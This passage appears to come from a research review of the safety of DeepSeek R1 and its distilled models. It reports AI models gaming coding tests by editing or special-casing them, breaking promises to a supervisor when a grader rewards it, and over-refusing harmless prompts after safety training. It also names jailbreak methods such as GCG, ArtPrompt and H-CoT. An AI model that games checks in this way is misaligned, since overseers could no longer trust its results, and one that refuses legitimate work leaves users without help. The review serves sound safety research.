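Thaman treats the gap as strong evidence that training dominated by RL is associated with more hacking, but not as proof that RL alone caused it. Another possible cause is that R1-Zero follows instructions poorly. On IF-Eval, a test of following format instructions, DeepSeek measured 46.6% for R1-Zero, 86.1% for V3 and 83.3% for R1. R1-Zero's most common exploit was to skip or fake required steps, which a model that ignores instructions would do more often. R1's score is much closer to V3's, so its exploit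 rate could be well below R1-Zero's 13.9%.

R1-Zero's result is still relevant to the distilled models because R1-Zero's behaviors could have passed through R1's cold-start examples to the checkpoint that generated the distilled models' training data. Rewriting and human checks of those examples probably removed some of these behaviors.

### Impossible coding tests

Another way to measure hacking is to use tests that no honest solution can pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, the instructions might require a function to return 2 while the test expects 3. A model can pass only by violating the instructions, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognizes them.

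The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 cheated on one set of tasks. Both cheated on more than 85% of the tasks when the prompt asked for a function that met the specification and passed all tests, and prohibited changes to the tests. When a stricter prompt told them to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. A comparison between R1 and a distilled model should therefore use several prompts.

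Zhong and colleagues tested no DeepSeek models, but *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much newer model than R1, cheated in 78 of 120 attempts at impossible coding tasks (65%). It edited the test file in 9 of these and rewrote its solution to satisfy the bad test in the other 69. It clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 23. In the same study, GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut when asked about hypothetical dilemmas, but cheated on 86% of the impossible tasks. Asking a distilled model whether it would cheat is therefore not enough to establish whether it does when it can.

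### Inability and unwillingness

A student may fail to cheat because it doesn't try or because it can't. The rate of successful exploits combines the two:

$$P(\text{successful exploit}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}).$$

Suppose a small student tries to cheat in 30% of tasks and succeeds in a fifth of those attempts, while R1 tries in 10% and succeeds in nine-tenths. The student's rate is 6% and R1's is 9%, so the student looks more restrained even though it tries three times as often. (These figures are invented.)

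ImpossibleBench counts only successful cheating, so it would miss failed attempts by weak students. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) looked for attempts instead. It gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, with test files they could edit, and used language models and human reviewers to inspect the solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes wrote the expected answers to a few tests into its code but still failed other tests it could see, so a pass rate would have missed these attempts.

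Khalifa and colleagues handled the problem differently in one of their coding tests, calculating the share of exploits only among solutions that passed the visible tests. This prevents a model that fails everything from getting a perfect score for honesty. But it also discards failed attempts, so it would be better to report both measures when evaluating the distilled models. Telling each model to cheat in a separate run would show whether it can.

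Chess would be a particularly poor test of the distilled models' willingness to cheat. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) describes the 70B distilled model as "floor-pinned" at chess, despite its strong scores in mathematics. A model that plays this badly is usually losing, so it has more occasion to cheat than a stronger player, but it may also be worse at finding a way to do it. These effects push its cheating rate in opposite directions, so the rate alone would be weak evidence of whether it is more willing to cheat than R1.

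### Learning to hack by imitation

Whether SFT spreads hacking seems to depend on how much of the data consists of hacks. For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on a dataset mostly of harmless reward hacks. According to Thaman's summary, the models hacked in new situations too, and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated ones. Imitation is therefore enough to teach the behavior. But DeepSeek selected its samples for correct answers, not for hacks, so this experiment is a poor guide to how often the distilled models hack.

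Khalifa and colleagues studied a situation much closer to that of the students. They used an arithmetic game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model could change both the file for its solution and the file containing the test. A response counted as a hack if it passed the test without solving the original problem.

Researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or nearly 190, were hacks that nobody had asked for. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it occasionally rewrote the test to accept anything. The researchers trained several smaller models on the filtered set, then trained them further with reinforcement learning, using the same flawed test as the reward.

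After SFT alone, the models almost never hacked the game. During RL, the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B rose to between 80% and 90%, and they exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Neither model learned to hack from RL without SFT. Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero even with both SFT and RL. When the team removed the hacks before SFT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct no longer learned to hack during RL, and it solved about 78% of the problems honestly.

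The student's exploits also resembled its teacher's. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always disabled the test, as o4-mini had done, whereas a smaller Qwen model that learned to hack through RL alone changed the target number. Imitation is therefore a likely explanation when a student and its teacher share an unusual exploit that the student's starting checkpoint doesn't use.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports a similar result on the same game, with hacks in a far larger share of the demonstrations (10%). SFT alone led to little hacking, while RL on the flawed test quickly led the model to exploit it. The SFT model also barely improved at the game, so its low hacking rate may partly reflect a lack of skill.

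These experiments suggest that if DeepSeek's data contained a few exploits, the released students would show almost no reward hacking. It might become visible if someone gave a student further RL with a flawed check. But o4-mini could edit the test file in the experiments, and DeepSeek doesn't describe similar access for the model that wrote the students' samples, so the students may never have seen that kind of exploit.

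### Sensitivity to the grader

RL may also teach models reward-seeking, which is broader than individual exploits. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. A model can reward-hack without reward-seeking, for example by habitually skipping difficult tests.

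The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers behavior $f$ and another authority, such as the user or developer, prefers the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies show the behavior:

$$R(\text{grader prefers } f) - R(\text{other authority prefers } f).$$

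A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preference over the user's. Changing both preferences together matters because a helpful model might otherwise treat what the grader rewards as evidence of what users want.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one RL run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, and could then finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

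| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 runs, so the growth in the gap is not due to chance. But the figures all come from one training run of one model, and the increase was weaker on some of the team's other coding tests. Two models that Redwood Research had trained by RL to hack coding tests also became more sensitive to the grader. On one coding-style choice, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

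SFT alone can also produce this sensitivity. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues used SFT to make a version of gpt-oss-120b that tries to please its grader. They had the model act on the grader's behalf, kept the outputs that did so, and rewrote the reasoning to present this as the model's own goal. This model sided with the grader over users by 81 points on the same style choice. The team suspects that this small amount of SFT teaches surface patterns rather than deep preferences. Still, a student could pick up the same tendency if its training trajectories often included reasoning about what a grader wants.

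### Predictions for R1 and its students

| Finding | Prediction for R1 | Prediction for the students |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero exploits tasks more than V3 (Thaman) | More exploits than V3, if RL is the cause | Fewer attempts than R1, unless they copied the habit |
| A few hacks in SFT data stay mostly hidden until RL (Khalifa and colleagues) | Its second RL stage may have amplified exploits in the 800,000 samples | Little hacking as released, possibly much more after RL with a flawed check |
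| Sensitivity to the grader grows during RL (Højmark and colleagues) | More sensitivity than the checkpoint before its second RL stage | Less sensitivity than R1, unless their trajectories taught it |

None of these three studies tested the predictions on R1 or its distilled models. All three make it more likely that R1 reward hacks more than those models, but a distilled model could have a low rate because its training data was clean, its hacking habits are hidden, or it lacks the skill to hack.

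Further RL could separate these explanations. An evaluator could train a student and its starting checkpoint with the same flawed coding tests and compare how quickly each learns to cheat. If the student learned sooner, that would suggest it had copied something from the trajectories it was trained on, although its greater coding skill could also help it find exploits. Running the same test on another copy of the starting checkpoint, fine-tuned on similar reasoning data without exploits, would control for that difference in skill. DeepSeek has run RL on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to test a reward for keeping to one language, but it reported only language consistency and benchmark scores, not hacking.

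## What the distillation data explain

DeepSeek trained the six distilled models only on about 800,000 samples, mostly mathematics and code. Training on these samples could have made them less safe than R1 in three ways.

| Explanation | What happens in training | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The student picks up the habits of the model that wrote the samples | Students with different starting checkpoints fail in similar ways, and students of another teacher fail differently |
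| Weakening | Fine-tuning on harmless problems erodes earlier safety training | A student is less safe than its starting checkpoint, whoever wrote the samples |
| Missing examples | The samples rarely show a model declining a harmful request | All six students comply too often, and more refusals in the data would have prevented it |

The weakening explanation can apply fully only to the 70B student, because no other student started from an instruct model. More than one explanation may be true of the same student.

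### Copying

The distilled models are less safe than R1 on plain harmful requests, which copying R1 itself can't explain. But the reasoning samples they were trained on came from an earlier checkpoint that hadn't gone through R1's final safety stage. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek rates even the finished R1, without its filter, as only moderately safe, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Marjanović and colleagues find R1's harmful responses unsurprising given how little safety training it had. The earlier checkpoint had even less, so a model that copied it closely would probably be less safe than R1.

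DeepSeek didn't release that checkpoint, so nobody outside the company can compare it with the students. Researchers can still check whether the students share patterns of behavior.

Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for such habits in the 8B and 7B students. They also tested Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba distilled from a larger Qwen3 model, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,446 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline. For each prompt, a model wrote five chains of thought, then five final responses to each chain. A judge model saw only the prompt and the final response, and scored it as

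$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refusal})\times\frac{\text{specificity}+\text{convincingness}}{2},$$

where refusal is 0 or 1 and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. A refusal therefore scores 0, and a detailed, convincing answer scores 1.

Much of a student's decision whether to refuse depends on what it happens to write while reasoning. If it decided before it started to reason, its responses to a prompt would vary as much within one chain as across all five. But the average standard deviation of the scores was 0.212 across chains and 0.108 within a chain for the 8B student, and 0.230 and 0.118 for the 7B student.

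To find where in the chain this happens, the team took 32 prompts on which the chain clearly determined the outcome. They cut each chain after every sentence and had the model continue ten times from each cut. The 8B student's outcome was usually settled early, often by the end of the first sentence, while GPT-OSS-20B's settled more gradually.

The team then made both students start their reasoning with opening sentences that the 8B student had written, 15 times per sentence. They published results for 28 openings across six harmful prompts. The table groups the openings by their effect on the 8B student.

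| Effect on the 8B student | Openings | Average score, 8B | Average score, 7B | Range of scores, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always refused (0.11 or less) | 12 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.33 |
| Mixed (0.18 to 0.60) | 6 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.51 to 1.00 |
| Mostly complied (0.77 or more) | 10 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.88 to 1.00 |

Every opening that clearly led the 8B student to refuse or comply pushed the 7B student the same way. Across all 28 openings, the correlation between the two models' scores is 0.95. It would probably be lower for a random set of openings, because the team chose prompts on which the chain made a large difference. The results also don't show how often the first sentence determines whether a model refuses or complies with ordinary harmful requests.

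Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the two students inherited these associations from their shared teacher, but say they didn't test this. There are two other possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that the openings work through their plain meaning, since a sentence that already commits to a task would push almost any language model toward finishing it. This probably explains some of the agreement. But some openings with opposite effects differ by only a few words and mean nearly the same thing. It would be odd for two models with different pre-training to react alike to such small differences unless their later training had taught them to.

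The other possibility is that any reasoning data of this kind would have had the same effect, regardless of its source. The experiment can't rule this out, because the two students share not only a teacher but also every problem, prompt format and filter that DeepSeek applied. Qwen3-8B would have been a useful control, since it learned from a different teacher, but the team didn't try the openings on it or on R1. They also didn't try the 7B student's openings on the 8B. The result is fairly good evidence that the shared samples shaped how these students refuse, but weak evidence that R1's particular habits are responsible.

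Two other experiments suggest that a student's safety can depend on which model wrote its training data. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trained students on safety reasoning from different teachers and found that the students' safety differed, but didn't simply follow the teacher's size or ability. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, had the 1.5B student and Qwen3-1.7B each write safety data in the same way. The 1.5B student's average failure rate, which combines harmful responses with refusals of harmless requests, fell by 14.3 points when it trained on Qwen3's data and by 8.0 points when it trained on its own. Both experiments used safety data, however, so they don't show that the choice of model matters as much for ordinary math and code samples.

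Copying also doesn't explain some differences between R1 and the students. The 70B student was much safer than R1 on cyberattack requests, and all six students censor political topics far less often than R1 does.

### Weakening

The idea that harmless training can make a model less safe goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The paper studied models that already had safety training, including Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning them on common, harmless datasets reduced their safety, but by less than fine-tuning on harmful examples did.

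Their work predates R1-style reasoning data, but Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found the same problem in models trained on harmless reasoning. After that training, the models complied more readily in general. They also reasoned in their chains of thought that harmful requests were less harmful than they were, which led them to comply instead of refusing, even without a jailbreak in the prompt.

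In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, a Korean team (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by testing separately whether models recognize harmful requests and how they respond to them. They tested five of the distilled models, from 1.5B to 32B, and two sizes of another reasoning model, s1.1. They had each model complete a sentence classifying a request as "benign" or "harmful", and compared the probabilities of the two words. Both the reasoning models and ordinary instruct models told harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, but only the reasoning models then gave harmful responses at a high rate.

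The team blames the structure of the reasoning. Models trained on math and code learn to restate a problem and then solve it, with no step for checking whether they should solve it. Instructing the models to consider harm first didn't fix this. One s1.1 model, asked for a sexist email about a colleague, reasoned that writing it would be unethical and then wrote it because the user had asked.

The developers of the s1.1 models usually fine-tune a Qwen2.5 instruct model on only about 1,000 reasoning examples. The 14B version complied with 87.2% of StrongREJECT's harmful requests, while the instruct models in the same study rarely gave harmful responses. If the 14B version was trained the usual way, a small amount of reasoning data removed most of a chat model's refusals. This result doesn't show whether it matters which model wrote the data, because R1 also wrote the reasoning for s1.1.

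There is good but incomplete evidence that distillation weakened the 70B student's existing safety training. The student became less safe on AIR-Bench after fine-tuning, by enough to account for its whole gap with R1 there. But it also resisted one set of jailbreaks slightly better after distillation and gave fewer harmful responses in Chinese. Weakening alone would have made these results worse too, so the samples must also have taught the student some caution.

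*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) also found that distillation from a reasoning teacher has mixed effects. In one privacy attack, distilled models leaked information 49.70% of the time, compared with 96.53% for the instruct baseline. They refused 32.00% of harmless moral questions, up from 0.52%. Simply losing safety training would not explain this increase, because it would make a model refuse less.

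### Missing examples

DeepSeek hasn't published how many of its samples contain a refusal, but some probably do. All six students refuse nearly every plain harmful request when they skip their reasoning, though they may have learned this from pre-training text.

A little reasoning makes little difference to the students' safety. Jiang and colleagues replaced the students' chains of thought with a short, fixed remark saying that they could answer without thinking much. The 1.5B student then responded safely to 71.2% of StrongREJECT requests, and the other five to between 94.2% and 99.7%. The students seem to become less safe when they write their own reasoning. Across R1 and all six students, 96% of safe chains of thought on StrongREJECT led to a safe answer, while 61% of unsafe ones led to an unsafe answer.

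The data may therefore have lacked reasoning that ends in a refusal, more than refusals in general. If DeepSeek left the chain of thought out of refusals, as it did for simple greetings, the distilled models would have learned to refuse only when they don't reason. R1's political refusals have an empty chain of thought, which fits this guess but doesn't confirm it.

If missing examples are the problem, adding them should help. Several teams have tried.

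### Adding safety data to the students

Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom fine-tuned R1 and all six distilled models on about 50,000 samples of their own. Some were safety instructions, especially on discrimination and infringement of rights, and the rest were reasoning samples meant to preserve the models' skills. These are the results on their Chinese benchmark, with R1's figures calculated from the published averages.

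| | Risk identification | Rejection | Responsibility | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six students, before | 74.0% | 59.4% | 50.7% | 3.1% |
| Six students, after | 83.1% | 66.9% | 65.9% | 1.6% |
| R1, before | 71.4% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 0.7% |
| R1, after | 91.7% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 0.0% |

(The paper's text says that rejections rose by 18.39 points over the seven models, but its own table gives 8.39.)

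Scores improved on every measure, but R1 gained more than the distilled models on two of them. Its lead in rejections grew from 8 points to 14, and it went from slightly behind the distilled models' average at identifying risk to well ahead. Its lead in responsible answers shrank from about 17 points to 13. A lack of safety examples is probably not the whole reason for the gap, because giving all the models the same examples should then have narrowed it on every measure.

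The models lost little reasoning ability. The 8B student had the largest drop on MATH-500, a mathematics test, at 3.1 points. All the models lost between 0.3 and 4.1 points on LiveCodeBench, while the 14B student gained 5.0 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The team didn't report a test of over-refusal.

The other teams worked mostly in English and made their data in different ways.

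- SafeChain has 40,000 examples, about 45% of them responses to harmful requests. Jiang and colleagues had the 70B student answer each request five times, and kept a request only if Llama Guard judged all five responses safe.
- STAR-1 has 1,000 examples, all responses to harmful requests. For *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave R1 a written safety policy along with each of about 41,000 requests. GPT-4o scored R1's responses, and the team kept only those with full marks, then cut them to a varied set of 1,000.
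- ThinkSafe has each student write its own data. Lee and colleagues told the student that a request was harmful and that it should refuse, kept the responses that Llama Guard passed, and trained the student on them without that instruction. They mixed in the student's ordinary responses to harmless requests.
- AltTrain has about 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. In and colleagues inserted a sentence into each chain of thought that states whether the request is harmful and why. The model then either refuses or goes on to solve the problem.

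Three of the teams tested more than one of these datasets. The table shows the share of StrongREJECT requests to which the 7B student didn't give a harmful response. The reasoning column gives the change in each team's average score, in points. Each team chose its own reasoning tests, so changes are easiest to compare within one team's results. The last column gives refusals of harmless prompts from XSTest.

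| Data | Tested by | Safe, before | Safe, after | Reasoning | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain | Jiang and colleagues | 36.4% | 53.4% | +4.6 | – |
| SafeChain | Lee and colleagues | 36.4% | 45.4% | +0.1 | 1.2% → 0.4% |
| SafeChain | In and colleagues | 26.5% | 28.4% | −10.6 | 0.0% → 0.8% |
| STAR-1 | Wang and colleagues | 36.1% | 99.0% | −3.0 | – |
| STAR-1 | In and colleagues | 26.5% | 91.0% | −1.4 | 0.0% → 30.0% |
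| STAR-1 | Lee and colleagues | 36.4% | 52.1% | −1.0 | 1.2% → 2.4% |
| ThinkSafe | Lee and colleagues | 36.4% | 58.2% | +0.4 | 1.2% → 0.4% |
| AltTrain | In and colleagues | 26.5% | 93.6% | −3.1 | 0.0% → 31.6% |

The same 1,000 STAR-1 examples made the 7B student almost perfectly safe in one study and only moderately safer in another. The most likely reason is the difference in training method. Wang and colleagues updated all of the model's parameters, and the Korean team tested the models Wang's team released. Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. A weak result from added safety data may therefore reflect less extensive training rather than a fault in the data.

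STAR-1 raised the safety rate of every student that Wang and colleagues tested. Averaged over four safety benchmarks, the rate rose from 35.8% to 90.3% for the 1.5B student and from 68.4% to 96.1% for the 32B. All five students became safer than the corresponding instruct models. Reasoning scores fell by 1.1 to 3.0 points in four students and rose by 1.3 points in the 32B.

The main drawback was over-refusal. In the Korean team's tests, STAR-1 led the 1.5B student to refuse 64.0% of harmless prompts and the 32B to refuse 9.6%. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by adding 915 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Averaged over two students, the share of XSTest prompts not wrongly refused rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, but the safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

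The repair is also less complete against jailbreak attacks. By the Korean team's measure, the 7B student still complied with 52.4% of WildJailbreak prompts after STAR-1 training, down from 91.6%. The team also tested ten harmful goals on each model, using an attack that starts with an innocent question and escalates over several turns. After STAR-1 training, this attack failed every time against the 7B and 8B students but succeeded four times against the 14B and five times against the 32B.

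ThinkSafe did best at avoiding side effects. The 8B student's rate of harmful responses on StrongREJECT fell from 54.0% to 26.5%, with almost no change in its reasoning score, and it refused only 1.6% of harmless prompts. The 1.5B student's rate fell less, from 82.1% to 74.1%, but its reasoning score rose by 3.5 points. Lee and colleagues assume that a student keeps some knowledge of safety from earlier safety training, and warn that the method may not work on models without any. But all three students they tested started from base models, so any safety knowledge ThinkSafe drew on must have come from pre-training or from DeepSeek's samples.

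*RealSafe-R1* (2025) compared its retrained 8B student with one trained on SafeChain. On plain StrongREJECT requests, the RealSafe-R1 student had a harmfulness score of 0.00, against 0.19 for the SafeChain student. The RealSafe-R1 student also scored higher on MATH-500 (91.73 against 90.07) and AIME 2024 (50.57 against 40.48). At every size, the RealSafe-R1 models refused more harmful requests than the original students, but they also refused more harmless ones.

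### Why some safety data work better

The students become safer when the refusals they train on include reasoning. When Wang and colleagues removed the reasoning from the STAR-1 examples, the 1.5B student's average safety rate after training was 54.1% instead of 90.3%, and the 7B's was 79.2% instead of 93.3%. Ordinary instruct models, by contrast, were safer when trained on the answers alone than when trained with the reasoning. Lee and colleagues also found that removing the reasoning from refusals eliminated ThinkSafe's gains for the 7B student. Both results support the idea that DeepSeek's samples lacked reasoning that ends in refusal.

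Training on answers alone can make a student model safer if there are enough of them, but it can also make the model much worse at programming. Jiang and colleagues trained students on the SafeChain requests with short, safe answers from GPT-3.5. The 7B student's safety rate on StrongREJECT rose to 95.2%, but its LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.3% to 14.5%. The training probably caused both changes by teaching the student to stop reasoning.

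The mix of harmful and harmless requests matters too. The Korean team varied the number of harmless examples in AltTrain and retrained the 7B student each time.

| Harmless examples | Harmful responses | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 84.4% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 78.0% |
| 50 | 11.2% | 51.6% |
| 100 | 14.3% | 31.6% |
| 500 | 73.4% | 2.0% |

The student gave harmful responses to 82.2% of requests before any of this training, so the safety data had almost no effect when combined with 500 harmless examples. The harmless examples contain R1's full reasoning, while the refusals are only a few sentences long, so harmless examples would make up most of the training text. This suggests that DeepSeek's samples could include thousands of refusals and still produce unsafe students, since math and code account for about 92% of the tokens.

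The trade-off isn't fixed, though. When the team enlarged the whole dataset to 3,000 examples, the 7B student gave harmful responses to 10.4% of requests and refused only 2.4% of harmless prompts.

SafeChain's share of harmless examples may also explain part of its poor results. More than half of its examples are harmless, compared with none of STAR-1's. The Korean team attributes the poor results to SafeChain's reasoning, which keeps R1's usual structure, and Wang and colleagues attribute STAR-1's advantage over SafeChain to better reasoning and stricter filtering, but neither comparison held the share of harmless examples constant. The number of examples seems to matter less. In Wang and colleagues' tests, training on the full SafeChain set made the 7B student only 3.5 points safer than training on a random 1,000 examples from it.

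### Why a repair doesn't identify the cause

These results show that SFT alone can make the students refuse most plain harmful requests, with a small loss in reasoning. The students' size, base models and lack of RL don't prevent this. R1 generated the reasoning in STAR-1, so training on R1's text doesn't necessarily make a student unsafe.

But an improvement after adding safety data doesn't prove that missing safety examples caused the problem, because all three explanations predict that the data would help. The new examples would replace any unsafe behavior the students had copied, and they would restore the 70B student's safety training if fine-tuning had weakened it.

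Safety data also help models that their developers had already trained for safety. STAR-1 raised the average safety rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 80.7% to 93.8%, and China Unicom's data improved R1. An improvement after adding refusals is therefore poor evidence that a model's earlier training had too few.

Separating the explanations would require training students on different data. A researcher could fine-tune copies of Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version on the same math and code problems, using R1's solutions for some copies and another teacher's for the rest. Half of the copies in each group would also train on a few thousand reasoned refusals from the start. A difference in safety between the two teachers' students would support copying, a loss of safety in the instruct copies would support weakening, and a difference between copies trained with and without refusals would support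 missing examples. DeepSeek hasn't released its 800,000 samples, so the experiment would need substitute data.

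## What the base model and model size explain

DeepSeek trained all six students on the same 800,000 samples, so the samples alone can't explain why one student is safer than another. The difference must come from the starting checkpoint, the model's size or the training settings. Nobody set out to test the effect of the base model, but the shared samples make the students a natural experiment.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of model size. *DeepSeek-R1* reports the same batch size and maximum length for every student, but within each model family, larger students had lower initial learning rates. An apparent effect of size could therefore be partly due to learning rate. The paper gives the number of epochs only as "2–3", so that may have varied too. The starting models also differed, with the 1.5B and 7B students trained from math models and the 70B student from a chat-trained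 one.

### Size within the Qwen family

Of the four distilled Qwen models, the 1.5B and 7B both started from math models, and the 14B and 32B both started from general ones. Comparing the two models within each pair isolates the effect of size fairly well, but the 7B and 14B differ in specialization as well as size.

The table shows how many points safer the larger distilled model was in the tests by Jiang and colleagues (first two rows) and Zhang and colleagues (last two).

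| Measure | 1.5B to 7B | 7B to 14B | 14B to 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, safety rate | +17.2 | +6.4 | +7.7 |
| WildJailbreak, safety rate | +0.8 | +5.2 | +2.4 |
| Chinese risk identification | +12.1 | +15.4 | +0.3 |
| Reduction in Chinese harm rate | +4.1 | +1.7 | +0.4 |

The larger student did better every time, but most of the reliable gains are among the smaller models. Three of the four gains from 1.5B to 7B exceed their margins of error, while none of the gains from 14B to 32B do, although the StrongREJECT gain comes close (7.7 ± 7.8). On WildJailbreak, even the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen students could be due to chance. With random sampling on a 50-prompt subset, the 32B scored lower than the 14B (53.6% versus 60.0%).

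The order changes on HarmBench. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested every student except the 70B. The table gives attack success rates for plain requests and three attacks. GCG uses the model's gradients to find a string of text that makes the model comply, ArtPrompt disguises words as pictures made of keyboard characters, and H-CoT inserts text that resembles the model's reasoning.

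| Student | Plain | GCG | ArtPrompt | H-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 34.4% | 33.4% | 32.8% | 35.5% |
| Qwen-7B | 40.9% | 43.1% | 40.9% | 43.7% |
| Llama-8B | 41.6% | 44.7% | 27.4% | 43.8% |
| Qwen-14B | 41.6% | 35.9% | 44.1% | 46.0% |
| Qwen-32B | 40.0% | 55.3% | 45.0% | 51.7% |

Although the smallest student was the least safe in the other two studies, here it has the lowest rate among the Qwen students in every column. Its lead on plain requests is within the margin of error, but GCG succeeded 22 percentage points more often against the 32B student than against the smallest (±7.5, assuming 320 prompts, a number inferred from the percentages).

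These results may be unreliable. The paper prints the same five figures for two other attacks, so at least one of those columns is probably wrong. It also reports that the students resisted every jailbreak on chemical and biological topics, but describes detailed chemical synthesis plans among their responses.

Still, they fit the earlier finding by Li and colleagues that larger students were more vulnerable to strong attacks. Size had no general relationship with safety across all 32 of their models, but larger models were less safe in the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families and safer in the Gemma family. A larger student therefore seems safer against plain requests, but not against strong attacks.

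### Qwen and Llama at similar sizes

The 7B Qwen and 8B Llama students are almost the same size. The Llama student was 10 points safer on StrongREJECT (±8) and 10 points better at identifying risk in Chinese (±3). ArtPrompt also worked less often against it. The two had nearly the same results on WildJailbreak, the Chinese harm rate and plain HarmBench requests.

There is little evidence that Llama is a safer family in general. Its modest apparent advantage here may reflect the starting models, since the Qwen student started from a math model and the Llama student from a general one. The 14B Qwen student also started from a general model, and it scored 4 points below the 8B Llama student on StrongREJECT, within the margin of error. In Chinese, it scored 5 points higher than the Llama student on identifying risks.

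The 32B Qwen and 70B Llama students are harder to compare. A plus sign in the last column means that the 70B did better.

| Measure | Qwen-32B | Llama-70B | 70B's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, safety rate | 50.5% | 55.3% | +4.8 ± 7.9 |
| WildJailbreak, safety rate | 57.2% | 67.2% | +10.0 ± 8.5 |
| Chinese risk identification | 82.1% | 82.6% | +0.4 ± 2.7 |
| Chinese rejection rate | 62.9% | 55.1% | −7.8 ± 6.3 |
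| Chinese harm rate | 0.9% | 3.5% | −2.6 ± 1.9 |

The 70B resisted English jailbreaks better but handled risky Chinese questions worse. At least four differences could have contributed to each gap:

$$\text{gap} = \text{family} + \text{size} + \text{chat training} + \text{learning rate}.$$

The 70B has 2.2 times as many parameters as the 32B, started from a checkpoint that Meta had already chat-trained, and used an initial learning rate a third of the 32B's. One measured gap between the two models isn't enough to work out how much each difference contributed, even if the effects simply add up.

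Borrowing the effect of size from the Qwen family doesn't help much. The 32B is about 2.3 times as large as the 14B and scored 2.4 points higher on WildJailbreak. If another doubling in size were worth the same, the other three causes would account for

$$(67.2-57.2)-(57.2-54.8)=7.6 \text{ points}.$$

But this estimate combines the sampling errors of three models, and its margin of error is about 15 points. The true remainder could be zero or more than 20 points. A larger test would shrink the margin but would not separate the effects of model family, chat training and learning rate.

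In the Chinese results, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had the lowest rejection rate (52.5%) of the six instruct models that Zhang and colleagues tested, and its student had the lowest rate of the six students. That instruct model was actually the student's starting checkpoint, so the student probably inherited some of this weakness.

Fine-tuning the base version of Llama 70B on the same data, at the same learning rate, would isolate the effect of chat training. Fine-tuning the base version of Qwen2.5-72B the same way would then allow a fair comparison of the Llama and Qwen families at almost equal size.

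### Chinese text and the 8B student

The 8B student identified risks in Chinese with 76.45% accuracy, compared with 69.18% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues attribute this improvement, like the 70B student's gains, to the Chinese text in DeepSeek's samples. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the math and general samples as mainly Chinese and English, so the students were trained on a good deal of Chinese, but the paper gives no proportions.

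The gain comes almost entirely from one topic. The number of questions in each category follows from the published percentages.

| Category | Questions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correct | 8B student correct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infringement of rights | 355 | 181 | 302 | +121 |
| Commercial violations | 254 | 209 | 216 | +7 |
| Security requirements | 99 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Violation of values | 399 | 346 | 343 | −3 |
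| Discrimination | 460 | 307 | 298 | −9 |
| Total | 1,567 | 1,084 | 1,198 | +114 |

Better Chinese reading alone does not seem to explain the student's scores, because it should have raised them in most categories. Across the categories other than infringement of rights, the student got seven fewer questions right than before distillation. The 70B Llama student was trained on the same Chinese text, and its overall accuracy fell by almost 5 points.

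The other half of the benchmark fits the explanation better. On risky questions about violations of values, the share of responsible answers was 17 points higher for the 8B Llama student than for its instruct sibling, and 10 points higher for the 70B Llama student than for its starting checkpoint. The three larger Qwen students scored 12 to 17 points below their instruct siblings, and Qwen models had probably been trained on much more Chinese text than Llama models before distillation.

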